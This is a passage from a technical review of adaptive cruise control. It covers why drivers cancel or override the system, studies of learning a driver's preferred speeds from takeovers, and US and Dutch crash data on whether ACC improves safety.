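*Resuming manual control or not* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) provides the motorway evidence that the Porsche study lacks. In 2015, 23 BMW employees each drove a BMW 5 Series once along the A99 near Munich at rush hour. The car's full-range ACC also worked in stop-and-go traffic. The researchers divided the driving into one-second steps and analysed the 23,568 in which ACC was on and following a vehicle. After excluding takeovers close to a lane change, they had 55 cases in which the driver cancelled ACC, by braking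 or with the button, and 106 in which the driver overrode it with the accelerator.

Their model gives each option a score in every second. Leaving ACC on scores zero. The scores for cancelling (Uc) and overriding (Uo) add up weighted factors, such as closing speed, and a term for the individual driver. The chance of cancelling is then:

P(cancel) = e^Uc ÷ (1 + e^Uc + e^Uo)

Because a takeover is unlikely in any one second, adding to a score in effect multiplies the chance of a takeover. The multipliers below follow from the fitted weights. A dash means the final model doesn't include that effect.

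| Situation | Chance of cancelling | Chance of overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle is 10 km/h slower than the car | × 2.9 | × 0.6 |
| Lead vehicle is slowing 1 m/s² harder than the car | × 4.1 | – |
| Another vehicle will cut in within 3 s | × 5.9 | – |
| Another vehicle has just cut in | – | × 6.8 |
| The car is braking at 1 m/s² | – | × 4.6 |
| ACC has been on for 5 s, not 60 s | × 1.6 | × 6.3 |
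| Motorway exit is less than 1.6 km away | × 6.9 | – |
| Close to an on-ramp | × 1.7 | × 1.7 |
| Car is 10 km/h above the set speed | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Time gap is 1 s shorter (above 30 km/h) | × 1.4 | – |
| Driver is a woman | – | × 0.4 |

The effects multiply, so a driver closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 km/h shortly before an exit is about 20 times as likely to cancel ACC as the same driver following steadily elsewhere. The effects of set speed and time gap are less certain.

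Drivers seem to have cancelled ACC mainly because of what they expected to happen next. In 86% of cancellations, the gap was still longer than the one they had chosen, and in 80% the car was travelling faster than the lead vehicle. Similarly, in McLaughlin's experiment, most drivers moved a foot towards the brake before ACC had started to slow the car. It is unclear from the motorway data whether the drivers wanted to slow down earlier or doubted that ACC would do it.

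Overriding looks more like a correction of something the car had just done. The car was already slowing down in 76% of overrides. The effect of a recent cut-in on overriding fits ACC's tendency to keep braking after the danger has passed. Almost half of all overrides came within seven seconds of the driver switching ACC on, perhaps because the car's first response was weaker than the driver wanted.

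Differences between drivers affected takeovers about as much as many of the traffic conditions did. In the same situation, a driver whose tendency to take over was one standard deviation above average was 2.4 times as likely to do so as an average driver, and 5.6 times as likely as a driver one standard deviation below average. Drivers who often cancelled the system also tended to override it often. Previous experience with driver assistance made no significant difference once the model accounted for the other factors.

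Varotto and colleagues suggest that personality or driving style may explain these differences, but each person drove only once, so some of the variation may come from the traffic that day. In the model, drivers can also foresee every cut-in three seconds ahead, which real drivers cannot do. The data include only 55 cancellations, so the estimated direction of each effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

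### Takeovers in everyday driving

Naturalistic studies record people's ordinary driving, with no experimenter in the car. They cover far more driving than the two company studies, but researchers usually have to infer why drivers took over.

Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, analysed 47 Subarus for the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Drivers used ACC and lane centring together in 20,043 periods, over 28,048 miles. A period ended when either function switched off. On trips where drivers used both functions together, the functions were on for an average of 7.2 minutes per trip, but a single period lasted only about 1.3 minutes.

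In 70% of cases the driver had accelerated in the two seconds before the period ended, and in 17% the driver had braked in the last three seconds. These figures are weak evidence of drivers' motives. Pressing the accelerator does not normally switch ACC off, so many of the periods may have ended because lane centring switched off. A curve followed in 51% of cases, which could mean the steering function was involved, but that share is hard to interpret unless we know how common curves were on the same roads. In 2,771 cases the data show no braking, accelerating, sharp steering or warning. Perez and colleagues recommend more research into why the systems switch off.

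In an earlier Virginia Tech study, 120 people each borrowed one of ten cars with partial automation for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both functions on. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) found that drivers responded well when the car asked them to take control. None of these requests was connected with the five minor crashes or 66 near-crashes in the data.

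Drivers start far more takeovers themselves than the car requests. In Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recordings of Tesla drivers, cited by Perez and colleagues, drivers started about 99% of nearly 19,000 Autopilot disengagements.

Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, used the MIT recordings to look for different kinds of takeover. They took 214 from eight Cadillac drivers using Super Cruise, a hands-free system, and 525 from eight Tesla drivers using Autopilot. A computer grouped takeovers in which the car moved similarly during the next ten seconds:

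- In about 63%, the car kept to motorway speed with little change in speed or steering.
- In about 23%, it was travelling fast and then braked clearly.
- The remaining 14% or so began at low speed, with strong acceleration or large steering movements.

When drivers took over by braking from high speed, it was often because they were about to leave the main road or enter slow traffic. In 42% of these takeovers with Super Cruise and 50% with Autopilot, the car left the main road within a minute, on average about 15 seconds after the takeover. In many of the others, it entered slow traffic. Peak braking averaged 2.0 m/s² in the Teslas and 4.9 m/s² in the Cadillacs. The Cadillac figure is surprisingly high for braking that drivers could plan.

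In a smaller group of takeovers, drivers may have been correcting the car. These Super Cruise drivers accelerated strongly at low speed after the car had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph, compared with 3.1 mph before the uneventful takeovers. Yang and colleagues think the drivers may not have wanted the braking. That is plausible, but there were only 12 such cases and nobody asked the drivers. In addition, all 16 drivers in the study were men, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye.

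### What happens after a takeover

Drivers usually make a small change and then hand control back to ACC. In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020) analysed the Munich drives again, this time including lane changes. Drivers cancelled ACC 119 times, 100 of them with the brake pedal, and overrode it 207 times. The table shows how long the average speed kept changing significantly.

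| Traffic | After cancelling ACC | After overriding ACC |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 126 to 105 km/h in 8 s | 115 to 119 km/h in 5 s |
| Medium | 102 to 83 km/h in 9 s | 98 to 99 km/h in 3 s |
| Dense | 44 to 34 km/h in 4 s | 37 to 45 km/h in 5 s |

The braking after a cancellation was mostly gentle. Average deceleration peaked at 1.0 to 1.2 m/s², which is within the range people find comfortable. It eased after a second or two, as drivers released the pedal.

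The gap first shrank because the car was still closing on the lead vehicle. In dense traffic it fell from 23 to 18 metres within two seconds. In light traffic it fell by almost 8 metres in one second. The average closing speed there was only 4 m/s, so part of the drop probably came from lane changes and cut-ins that gave the car a new lead vehicle. After drivers overrode ACC, the gap grew slightly in light and dense traffic, even though they were accelerating. This suggests traffic ahead was pulling away and ACC was following too slowly for them.

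Ten seconds after a cancellation, ACC was on again in 29% of cases, including those where the driver was also pressing the accelerator. Ten seconds after an override began, the driver was still overriding in 43% of cases, and ACC had control again in most of the others. The Porsche drivers also handed control back each time, but the researchers had told them to.

Varotto and colleagues examined two drivers closely and found that both slowed more sharply just after cancelling ACC than when driving manually in similar traffic. One slowed at an average of 1.15 m/s² after cancelling, compared with 0.18 m/s² in manual driving, and the other at 0.72 m/s² compared with 0.20 m/s². The researchers interpret the slowing after a cancellation as a way of reducing a feeling of risk. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that drivers have already decided to slow down when they cancel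 ACC, and usually cancel it by pressing the brake, whereas manual driving includes many moments when they have no such plan.

### Does a takeover mean the driver is dissatisfied?

Researchers generally assume that frequent takeovers are linked to dissatisfaction, as Schwager (2026) notes in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*. The Porsche study supports this as a tendency across drivers, but a single takeover is a much weaker sign of dissatisfaction because many takeovers are a normal part of the journey.

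In a 2015 road experiment by Pereira and others, which Varotto and colleagues cite, 51% of ACC cancellations happened when the driver was leaving the motorway. A driver who cancels ACC to take an exit may have been happy with it until then. A 2008 Dutch field test by Viti and others, also cited there, found that only 5 to 10% of cancellations involved hard braking.

Some drivers take over for reasons that have little to do with how well the car drives. For *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 35 American drivers with at least six months' experience of partial automation. One switched the system off when running late. Another worried that other drivers would think the car's hesitant driving was the owner's. Several wanted to be in control where someone could get hurt, because they would feel responsible whatever the system did.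 Some of the interviews were about systems that also handle junctions and lane changes, so not all of these reasons apply to ACC.

Drivers can also be uncomfortable without taking over. One Tesla driver said the car pulled out at a junction in front of traffic that the driver would have waited for. The driver found this more aggressive than necessary but not dangerous, and did not mention taking over. Another said that abrupt speeding up and slowing down in town caused car sickness. In the Federal Highway Administration's experiment, drivers using ACC rated its gap as too long or too short 27% of the time. Four of the 17 Porsche drivers were neutral or dissatisfied even about situations where they had not taken over.

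The most dissatisfied drivers may never take over from ACC because they leave it off. Several interviewees avoided using it in cities, where they would have had to restart it at every stop. A carmaker that counts takeovers across all its cars could see the number fall after an unpopular update because the drivers who disliked it had stopped using ACC. The count is easier to interpret alongside a record of how often, and on which roads, drivers switch ACC on.

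Repeated takeovers are better evidence of a preference than isolated ones. If a driver accelerates at the same roundabout every morning, the reason is probably the speed set by the system rather than traffic. But in the later work, Schwager found that individual drivers were rarely consistent enough to justify changing the system's general behaviour for them. They intervened consistently only at particular places.

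## Would a car that learns from its driver solve the problem?

A car that learns from its driver could avoid many of the takeovers drivers make out of preference, which were more than half of all takeovers in the Porsche commuter study. Learning would not help the car detect a stopped vehicle sooner or give way at a junction. How much it could achieve depends on whether drivers have consistent preferences that show in their behaviour, and whether the car should follow them.

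### Do people want a car to drive as they do?

Many designers assume that drivers want a car that drives like them. To test this, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later to be driven by it. The students then rated four styles: a defensive one, an aggressive one, another participant's and their own, which the researchers had disguised by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering.

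The students preferred a more defensive style than their own, with longer gaps and earlier braking, but they mostly chose the style they believed was theirs. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. While the car was replaying one student's own driving, the student remarked that it left more room than they would have.

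*The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues, 2016) also found that people preferred defensive driving, this time on real roads in a supposedly automated car that a human was secretly driving. Even people who drove assertively themselves did not necessarily want the car to do so.

Other experiments suggest that people tend to prefer their own driving style. In a simulator study of overtaking, *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016), most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one, and everyone disliked small safety margins combined with strong acceleration. In a related report with 35 participants, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, many people liked their own style, but not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain other styles.

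In *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang (2021) used a questionnaire to classify 32 people as aggressive or defensive drivers. Participants trusted and accepted the simulated car more, and took over less often, when its driving style matched their own.

Differences in method probably explain much of this split:

- **What people compared.** Basu's students could choose between four styles. Ma and Zhang's participants each experienced only one, so the result shows how well people accept a matching style, not which style they would pick.
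- **Who took part.** Ma and Zhang left out everyone with a moderate questionnaire score, which makes a difference between the two groups easier to find.
- **Where people sat.** Yusof's participants sat in the back, according to Schwager, and passengers may want a gentler ride than drivers do.
- **What "aggressive" meant.** Ma and Zhang's aggressive car averaged 52 mph in a 45 mph zone and braked for junctions at 2.2 m/s². A car that tailgated would probably have had fewer admirers.

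The most relevant experiment for ACC is a 2016 study by de Gelder and others, which Schwager reviews. Twenty people sat in the driver's seat of a real car as it approached a slower vehicle under an adjustable ACC. Most liked a style close to their own but slightly more defensive. This finding seems the best short answer for following traffic, although the experiment tested only one manoeuvre.

In the commuter study, drivers who took over out of preference mostly wanted to go faster. That is consistent with this finding if the factory tuning is more cautious than both the way they drive and the way they would like the car to drive.

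Some complaints have little to do with style. eDriving, a driver-safety company, describes a study in which 51 employees of IIHS and its sister organisation drove one of five cars for between a day and three weeks. They preferred ACC that made smooth, gradual changes and consistently detected moving vehicles ahead. A carmaker can improve both for everybody without learning anything about the individual, although David Kidd, who led the study, said drivers want such features "to fit into their driving style". People who work in road safety may notice faults that other drivers overlook.

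### Four ways to fit the car to the driver

| Approach | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tuning | Tests with many drivers | A compromise suits some people badly |
| Gap and mode menus | The driver's choice | One setting changes behaviour the driver already liked |
| Copying manual driving | Recordings of the driver without ACC | It copies habits the driver may not want from the car |
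| Learning from takeovers | Repeated takeovers, with their place and reason | It misreads the reason or learns an overreaction |

Menus are the simplest form of personalisation, and the driver can see what has changed. *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization* (2023) lists time gap, acceleration, braking and desired speed among the quantities that make up a driving style. A menu can offer these separately or in bundles. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization* describes earlier work on automated motorway driving with three bundles: defensive, relaxed and sporty. Users in that work often settled on a stable configuration.

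Driving modes that bundle several settings work poorly for a driver who objects to only one thing. One commuter in the Porsche study rarely intervened on straight roads or at changes of speed limit, but sped up on 91% of the roundabout passes where that was possible. A sporty mode might suit this driver at roundabouts but make the rest of the journey worse.

Copying manual driving takes less effort from the driver, since the car can record how they follow and brake when ACC is off. Schwager found that most researchers then judge the copy by how closely it matches the recording, without asking the driver to try it, so they don't learn whether anyone likes it. If Basu's result holds more widely, an aggressive driver could find an accurate copy of their own driving too aggressive.

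A takeover is better evidence in one respect, because the driver is responding to what the car is doing. Guo and Jia, whose work Schwager also reviews, adjusted a simulated ACC after each drive according to the driver's interventions. Takeovers fell to zero after two rounds, but only two people took part.

### General rules and particular places

Schwager used the commuter data to ask what kind of adjustment would have helped. A carmaker could change the speed for everybody or for one driver, and either everywhere or at one place. Each option makes sense only if the drivers it covers intervene consistently enough in the places it covers.

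Schwager measured the intervention rate, which is the number of passes on which a driver sped up or slowed down, divided by the number on which they could have done so. Schwager left out passes where slower traffic held the car back, because the driver could not have sped up even if they wanted to.

The last two columns of the table count each place separately for each driver, and include it only if that driver had at least three usable passes there. Schwager called a driver consistent at a place if they intervened in the same direction on at least two-thirds of passes. If they did so on a quarter or less, Schwager judged that no change was necessary, and anything in between was inconsistent.

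| Type of place | Passes where driver sped up | Passes where driver slowed down | Places with consistent takeovers | Places with inconsistent takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 34% | 3% | 33% | 12% |
| Higher limit ahead | 27% | 0% | 23% | 12% |
| Lower limit ahead | 20% | 0% | 19% | 9% |
| Roundabout | 66% | 1% | 70% | 17% |
| Bend | 16% | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Turn | 18% | 12% | 27% | 12% |

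No single change would have suited everyone. Even at roundabouts, drivers did not change the speed on about a third of passes. Setting general rules for each driver did little better. Only four of the 17 drivers intervened in the same direction on at least 90% of passes for any type of place, and all four did so at roundabouts. Lowering the threshold to 80% would have added a driver who sped up in 81% of turns but slowed down in 13%, where a rule to take every turn faster would have been wrong.

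The pattern was much clearer at particular places. Across 1,185 combinations of driver and place, drivers intervened consistently in 29%, rarely or never in 59% and inconsistently in only 12%. Three passes are very few, so some of this could be luck. But if every driver had intervened at random on 30% of passes, close to the overall average, more than a third of the combinations would have looked inconsistent. The pattern therefore seems real, even if the classification of any one place is unreliable.

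About 84% of the 1,500 preference takeovers at these places happened where the driver was consistent. Schwager treats this as the largest share that local adjustments could remove. The real share would be lower, because the estimate uses the same passes that identified the places. Learning by place also doesn't help on roads the driver has never used, where a general rule would be most valuable. Too few commuters shared the same roads to test whether everybody wanted a change at the same spot.

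### How a takeover becomes a new speed

Schwager then built a prototype that learns a driver's preferences by location. In the full design, software must first separate takeovers that express a preference from those with another cause, such as a red light. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 92.1%. F1 combines the share of selected takeovers that did express a preference with the share of all such takeovers that the classifier found. Missing information about surrounding traffic was a main cause of its errors.

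If the driver has intervened consistently at a place, the prototype changes the planned speed there. For a pedal takeover it works like this:

1. It compares the speed the driver chose, metre by metre, with the speed the car had planned.
2. It stretches the driver's section backwards by half its length, because people react late. If the driver pressed the accelerator for 80 metres, the change now begins 40 metres earlier. The shift is never more than three seconds of driving, and it can be smaller near sharp bends.
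3. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join the preceding speed without a jump.
4. It averages the result with the planned speed, because dissatisfied drivers often press the pedal harder than they need to.
5. It smooths the curve and stores it for the next pass.

Suppose the car plans to hold 60 km/h and the driver accelerates to 70. The next plan peaks at about 65 km/h. If the driver accelerates to 70 again, the following plan peaks at 67.5. Each takeover halves the remaining difference, so one excessive press of the accelerator has a limited effect, but a driver who wants 70 has to repeat the correction several times.

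The prototype treats changes to the set speed differently, adopting them in full on the assumption that a driver who presses a button chose the speed deliberately. If the driver makes the change within four seconds of entering a new speed-limit zone, the prototype applies it from the start of that zone next time.

### The simulator test

Forty-six Porsche employees who regularly used driver assistance tried the prototype in a moving simulator, and 43 provided valid results. The route was 4.5 km of rural road with bends and changing speed limits. After two introductory drives, participants drove three times with the fixed system. They could intervene as they wished on the first two and did not intervene on the third. They then did the same with the learning system, which had already adapted to their second drive with the fixed system. They knew that the systems adapted to drivers in some way,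 but not how the two differed.

| Measure | Fixed system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the car's speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Satisfaction with how often they had to intervene (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 4.23 |
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Driving time with a pedal takeover | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Driving time with a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
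| Driving time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

All these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of the 43 participants rated the learning system's speed higher. These are large improvements after only one or two rounds of learning.

The takeover figures measure time rather than the number of interventions, so a driver who raised the set speed once could add a long stretch of driving to the total. With the learning system, a set speed carried over from an earlier drive no longer counted as a takeover. Much of the drop in takeovers therefore came from the car storing the driver's set speed, which is useful but does not require a sophisticated algorithm. Pedal takeovers fell by almost half, which is better evidence that the new speed curves worked.

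Everybody tried the fixed system first because the learning system needed data from it. Participants may therefore have intervened less later because they had got used to the route or the simulator. Schwager thinks this effect was limited, as they had already completed five drives before the learning system took over. Takeovers also rose slightly from one drive to the next within each system, which is further evidence against a steady decline through practice. It is harder to rule out the effect of order on the ratings, because people who know they are testing an adaptive system may expect the later version to be better.

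The test cannot separate the benefit of personal learning from that of simply choosing a better speed. Most commuters had wanted to go faster, and eleven simulator participants criticised the fixed system for sticking rigidly to the speed limit and changing speed abruptly whenever the limit changed. A slightly faster, smoother car might have pleased many of them without any personal learning. Comparing speeds learned from each driver with speeds learned from someone else would have been more informative.

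The simulated route also had no other traffic, and it had no turns or roundabouts because the simulator could not rotate far enough. Schwager could therefore treat every takeover as a preference and leave out the classifier. The sessions were also too short for the consistency check, and those two steps are the hard parts on a real road. The participants all worked for a sports car maker and already used driver assistance, so their wishes and patience may not be typical.

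Without the consistency check, the system learned accidental inputs from four people, such as pushing the control stalk the wrong way, and they then had trouble getting rid of the unwanted behaviour. Twelve participants complained that the car gave no explanation of its behaviour. It could show a set speed of 70 km/h while driving at a different, learned speed, which some found confusing. A message on the display and a way to delete a learned change would deal with much of this.

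Drivers still took over during the test, which was too short to show whether they would eventually have stopped. Drivers who intervened more tended to be less satisfied, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.060 for satisfaction with the speed and 0.096 for general satisfaction). A carmaker should therefore ask drivers what they think as well as count their takeovers.

### Learning how a driver overtakes

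Location helps little in predicting what a driver wants when overtaking, which can happen anywhere on a motorway. In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) use the situation just before the manoeuvre to try to predict how much acceleration the driver wants. In their example, a driver steers out to overtake with ACC on, finds the acceleration too weak and presses the accelerator.

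One experienced commuter drove a Renault Austral on a three-lane French motorway in light traffic. On one round trip the driver had to let ACC control the acceleration, on another the driver could override it, and on a third the driver did not use ACC. The researchers identified 223 overtakes and used 140 of them for training, including 88 driven by hand and 52 in which the driver overrode ACC.

A computer sorted the accelerations into three typical curves, which peaked at about 0.15, 0.08 and 0.01 m/s². A classifier then used eleven measurements, including the car's speed, how far that was below its target speed, and its distance to the slower vehicle, to choose a curve. Tested on a fifth of the data, it chose correctly in 89% of cases, or about 25 out of 28. Finally, a neural network adjusted the chosen curve to fit the particular overtake.

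For the overrides, the predicted acceleration was wrong by 0.031 m/s² on average, which is a fifth of the peak of the strongest typical curve and more than a third of the peak of the middle one. The predicted and actual curves had similar shapes, with an average correlation of 0.80. The neural network's final adjustment reduced the average error by only about 5%, so most of the accuracy came from choosing the right curve.

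The accelerations are surprisingly low. Even 0.15 m/s² held for ten seconds adds only about 5 km/h. Averaging many overtakes into one curve may have flattened the peaks, but it is hard to tell from these numbers how the car would feel to its driver.

Xu and colleagues treat an override as the acceleration the driver wanted. Schwager's prototype moves only halfway towards it, because an irritated driver may overshoot. Schwager's assumption seems safer, at least until drivers have tried the result. The overtaking model's training data also excluded occasions when the driver was free to override ACC and chose not to. A working system would need such examples to learn when to leave the acceleration unchanged. So far the model has only predicted recorded driving, but a simulator study in which it controls the car has begun.

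### What the car should not learn

Drivers can have consistent habits that the car should not copy, such as speeding. Many commuters set a speed slightly above the limit on straight roads. A car that learned this habit would exceed the limit by a fixed amount by default, which UN Regulation 171 forbids for partial automation. If a legal version of the prototype had to keep to the limit, it would probably please drivers less than the simulator version did.

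Very short gaps raise a similar problem. A driver who often closes to 0.7 seconds may be watching traffic several cars ahead, but a car that learned this gap would keep it even when the driver was not looking that far ahead. ISO sets 0.8 seconds as the minimum gap for the system, but this does not show that 0.8 seconds is a wise gap to learn.

The car should give little weight to a single unusual day, such as one when a driver who is late for work presses the accelerator at ten places where they are normally content. The simulator version would have changed all ten at once, while a rule that requires takeovers on at least two of three passes would have changed none. Takeovers on separate days are even better evidence. It would also be sensible to require less evidence to lengthen the gap or slow down in a bend than to do the opposite, because a mistake in the cautious direction usually does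 less harm.

In a shared car, the system has to identify the driver. If it relies on the key, someone who borrows a key gets a driving style learned from another person. The driver may not notice the mistake, since between 46 and 67% of students in Basu and colleagues' simulator, depending on the task, failed to identify their own style. Showing the active profile's name when the car starts would help, and an unknown driver should get the factory tuning.

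A limit on learning can be quite simple. Take the 200-metre bend from earlier, now with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The car plans 72 km/h, and the driver accelerates to 90 every morning. Averaging gives a new plan of 81 km/h. Before using it, the car checks three maximum speeds:

- The speed limit is 80 km/h.
- A sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² allows 88 km/h.
- The driver can see 70 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within that distance from 21.9 m/s, or 79 km/h.

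The car uses the lowest of the four figures, 79 km/h. This is faster than the factory plan and closer to what the driver wants, but further takeovers at 90 km/h would not raise it.

The car has to recalculate the maximum speed each time instead of storing 79 km/h. On a wet road where it could brake at only 3 m/s², the same view would allow 64 km/h, which is below the originally planned speed. The calculation also needs an estimate of how far the driver can see, which an ordinary speed-limit map does not provide. Without that estimate, the car should keep its factory speed in that bend.

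The driver can still press the accelerator and take the bend at 90 km/h. The takeover count for that bend would then never reach zero, and a carmaker that judged the system only by that count would be tempted to loosen the limit.

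## Does adaptive cruise control make driving safer?

ACC could prevent crashes by keeping a steady gap and braking when the driver is slow to notice that traffic has slowed. It could also cause crashes, because a driver who rarely has to brake may watch the road less closely and respond later when the system misses something. Experiments show both effects. It is still unclear from crash records which effect is larger, partly because the records rarely show whether ACC was on.

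### Steadier driving and wandering attention

In a European field test of more than 900 cars and trucks that began in 2008, harsh braking fell by 67% with ACC and collision warning together, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Adaptive cruise control and forward collision warning systems can reduce harsh braking* (2014). The figure doesn't separate the effect of ACC from that of collision warning. Aldugom, Izen and colleagues' *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models* (2025), a literature review from the engineering consultancy Exponent, found that most studies report longer time gaps with ACC. This is consistent with Varotto and colleagues' finding that short gaps were rarer. In a 2006 experiment that the review describes, ACC gave drivers a larger safety margin when the lead vehicle braked mildly or moderately. The experiment also included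 severe braking, where ACC's limited braking would matter most, but the review doesn't mention a benefit in that case.

Some changes in behaviour make driving less safe. Drivers speed more with ACC on, and *Behavioural effects of Advanced Cruise Control Use*, a meta-analysis, linked higher speeds and shorter following gaps to the systems that intervene more.

The evidence on attention is mixed too. Several of the studies that Aldugom and colleagues reviewed found that drivers looked at the road ahead less with ACC on. But in one from 2016, most glances away were still related to driving, such as checking mirrors or instruments, and others found that drivers looked back at the road when a hazard developed. A 2016 study found that drivers using ACC did more tasks unrelated to driving, but only if they had used it before. In a 2021 study, however, drivers did fewer such tasks with ACC than without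 it, and fewer still as they gained experience.

### What the US crash records show

The best-known crash evidence comes from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims. In 2021 HLDI compared claim rates for Nissan, BMW and Mini cars with different equipment. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, then studied the same cars using police crash reports from 17 US states between 2013 and 2022.

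HLDI's data come from insurers that cover 85% of private vehicles in the United States, but they do not show the type of road. Cicchino counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, on motorways and similar roads, and divided them by miles driven, estimated from odometer readings. Cicchino's model also adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the state, the model year and other safety equipment.

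The table gives the main results that IIHS (2024) reported. The percentages compare each group with cars that had no crash avoidance features. "Claims" are for damage to other people's property, and "crashes" are those in which the Nissan rear-ended another vehicle.

| Equipment | Nissan claims | BMW and Mini claims | Nissan crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and AEB | −8% | −13% | −49% |
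| The same plus ACC | no further reduction | −25% | −54% |
| The same plus partial automation | no further reduction | no significant further reduction | −62% |

AEB appears far more effective in the last column because it acts mainly on front-to-rear crashes, while the claims also include minor damage such as scraped doors and parking bumps.

Two of the columns appear to favour ACC, but the BMW data cannot show whether ACC or better AEB prevented the crashes. BMW and Mini claims were 13% below the baseline with collision warning and AEB alone, and 25% below it when ACC was added, a difference of about 14% in the number of claims. However, Cicchino found that the BMWs with ACC also had better AEB. It used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at all speeds, while the AEB in cars without ACC stopped working above 35 mph. Cicchino therefore did not study these cars' front-to-rear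 crashes.

The Nissans did not have that problem, because their AEB was the same with or without partial automation. Cars with partial automation had about 25% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with only collision warning and AEB. To check whether partial automation caused the difference, Cicchino looked at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use it. The difference was just as large there, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible for much of it.

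Headlights may help explain the differences in crash rates, which were greatest in the dark. Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have the better headlights. Other IIHS research found that headlights the institute rates "acceptable" reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with those it rates "poor".

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which seems right for the cars in these studies, from model years 2013 to 2019. This doesn't show that ACC has no effect, and newer systems may work better. An analysis of General Motors cars from 2022, which Cicchino cites, also found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. A 2023 study found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than with ACC alone or in manual driving, but this does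 not necessarily mean they crashed less.

### Why the effect of ACC is hard to find

The effect of ACC on safety is hard to measure partly because the system may be in use for only a small share of crashes. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had 10% of the crashes. If drivers used ACC for half of their interstate driving and nowhere else, and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had while using it, total crashes would fall by just 1%, which would be very hard to detect in insurance claims.

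In the same figures, crashes per mile were about 68% lower on interstates than on other roads, so a system that people used only on interstates would appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes even if it did nothing. Cicchino describes a 2024 reanalysis of Tesla's published crash rates that corrected for the amount of motorway driving. After that correction, the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

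Drivers choose when to use ACC, which adds another bias. They probably switch it on when traffic is calm and they expect few surprises, and off when the road gets difficult, so comparing miles with ACC on and off makes the system look safer than it is. Comparing cars with and without ACC, as Cicchino did, avoids this problem but includes many miles on which nobody used it.

Better AEB also leaves fewer crashes for ACC to prevent. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, from PARTS, a research partnership that includes carmakers, matched equipment data to police reports for 98 million vehicles and found that AEB halves rear-end crashes. A newer PARTS analysis found that AEB reduces rear-end crashes with injuries by up to 60%, with the best results in cars from 2021 to 2023. A study that compares newer cars with ACC to older cars without it could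 easily attribute the effect of better AEB to ACC.

### The Dutch reports of more crashes with ACC

*Rethinking Advanced Driver Assistance System taxonomies*, a Dutch review of real-world results for 28 vehicle functions, links ACC to 1.8% more crashes overall. One data point showed an 8% increase, while others showed a slight reduction. Smith (2025) described the review in a February 2025 news report headlined *Adaptive Cruise Control Leads to More Accidents, Study Says*. Nevett, in *This common safety feature may increase the chance of a car crash*, gives the 8% as the review's finding, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

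The review reports a 12% increase for conventional cruise control. The Dutch insurers' association, the Verbond van Verzekeraars, had published the same figure a year earlier in *Geavanceerde rijhulpsystemen (ADAS)* (2024). The review may therefore be repeating the insurers' result rather than independently confirming it.

The insurers analysed 692,951 private cars, 14.9% of which had at least one crash between 2015 and 2022. They adjusted for the car's age, weight, power, price, make and mileage, and for the policyholder's age, experience and place of residence. The association's English notice, *Lane-keeping and Collision Detection reduce crash risk by more than 30 percent*, lists ACC and conventional cruise control as systems that may increase crash risk.

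Three years earlier, the same association's *Rijhulpsystemen en ongevalskansen* (2021) had found the opposite. Among nearly a million cars, those with ACC were less likely to cause a crash in 2019. A likely reason for the difference is that carmakers often sell ACC together with AEB and lane keeping, which makes their effects hard to separate. The later study examined how the systems overlap, so it should separate them better. Its estimated reduction for lane keeping was also smaller, at 37% rather than up to two-thirds, which suggests that the earlier estimate for each system included some of the others' effects.

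Even the later result probably does not show how using ACC affects a driver's risk. Neither study recorded whether the system was on. If the American figures are roughly right for the Netherlands, ACC would be on during driving that accounts for about 5% of crashes. ACC would have to make that driving 2.6 times as dangerous to raise total crashes by 8%, and conventional cruise control would have to make it 3.4 times as dangerous to raise them by 12%. Effects that large are hard to believe. The increase for conventional cruise control was also larger on days with severe weather warnings, when most drivers would presumably leave it off. Differences between owners, or between their journeys, seem a better explanation for most of the increase.

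An increase of 1.8% is harder to dismiss, since it would require only 36% more crashes while ACC is on. Distraction could plausibly produce an increase of that size, but so could many small biases in the data.

### When ACC silently fails to brake

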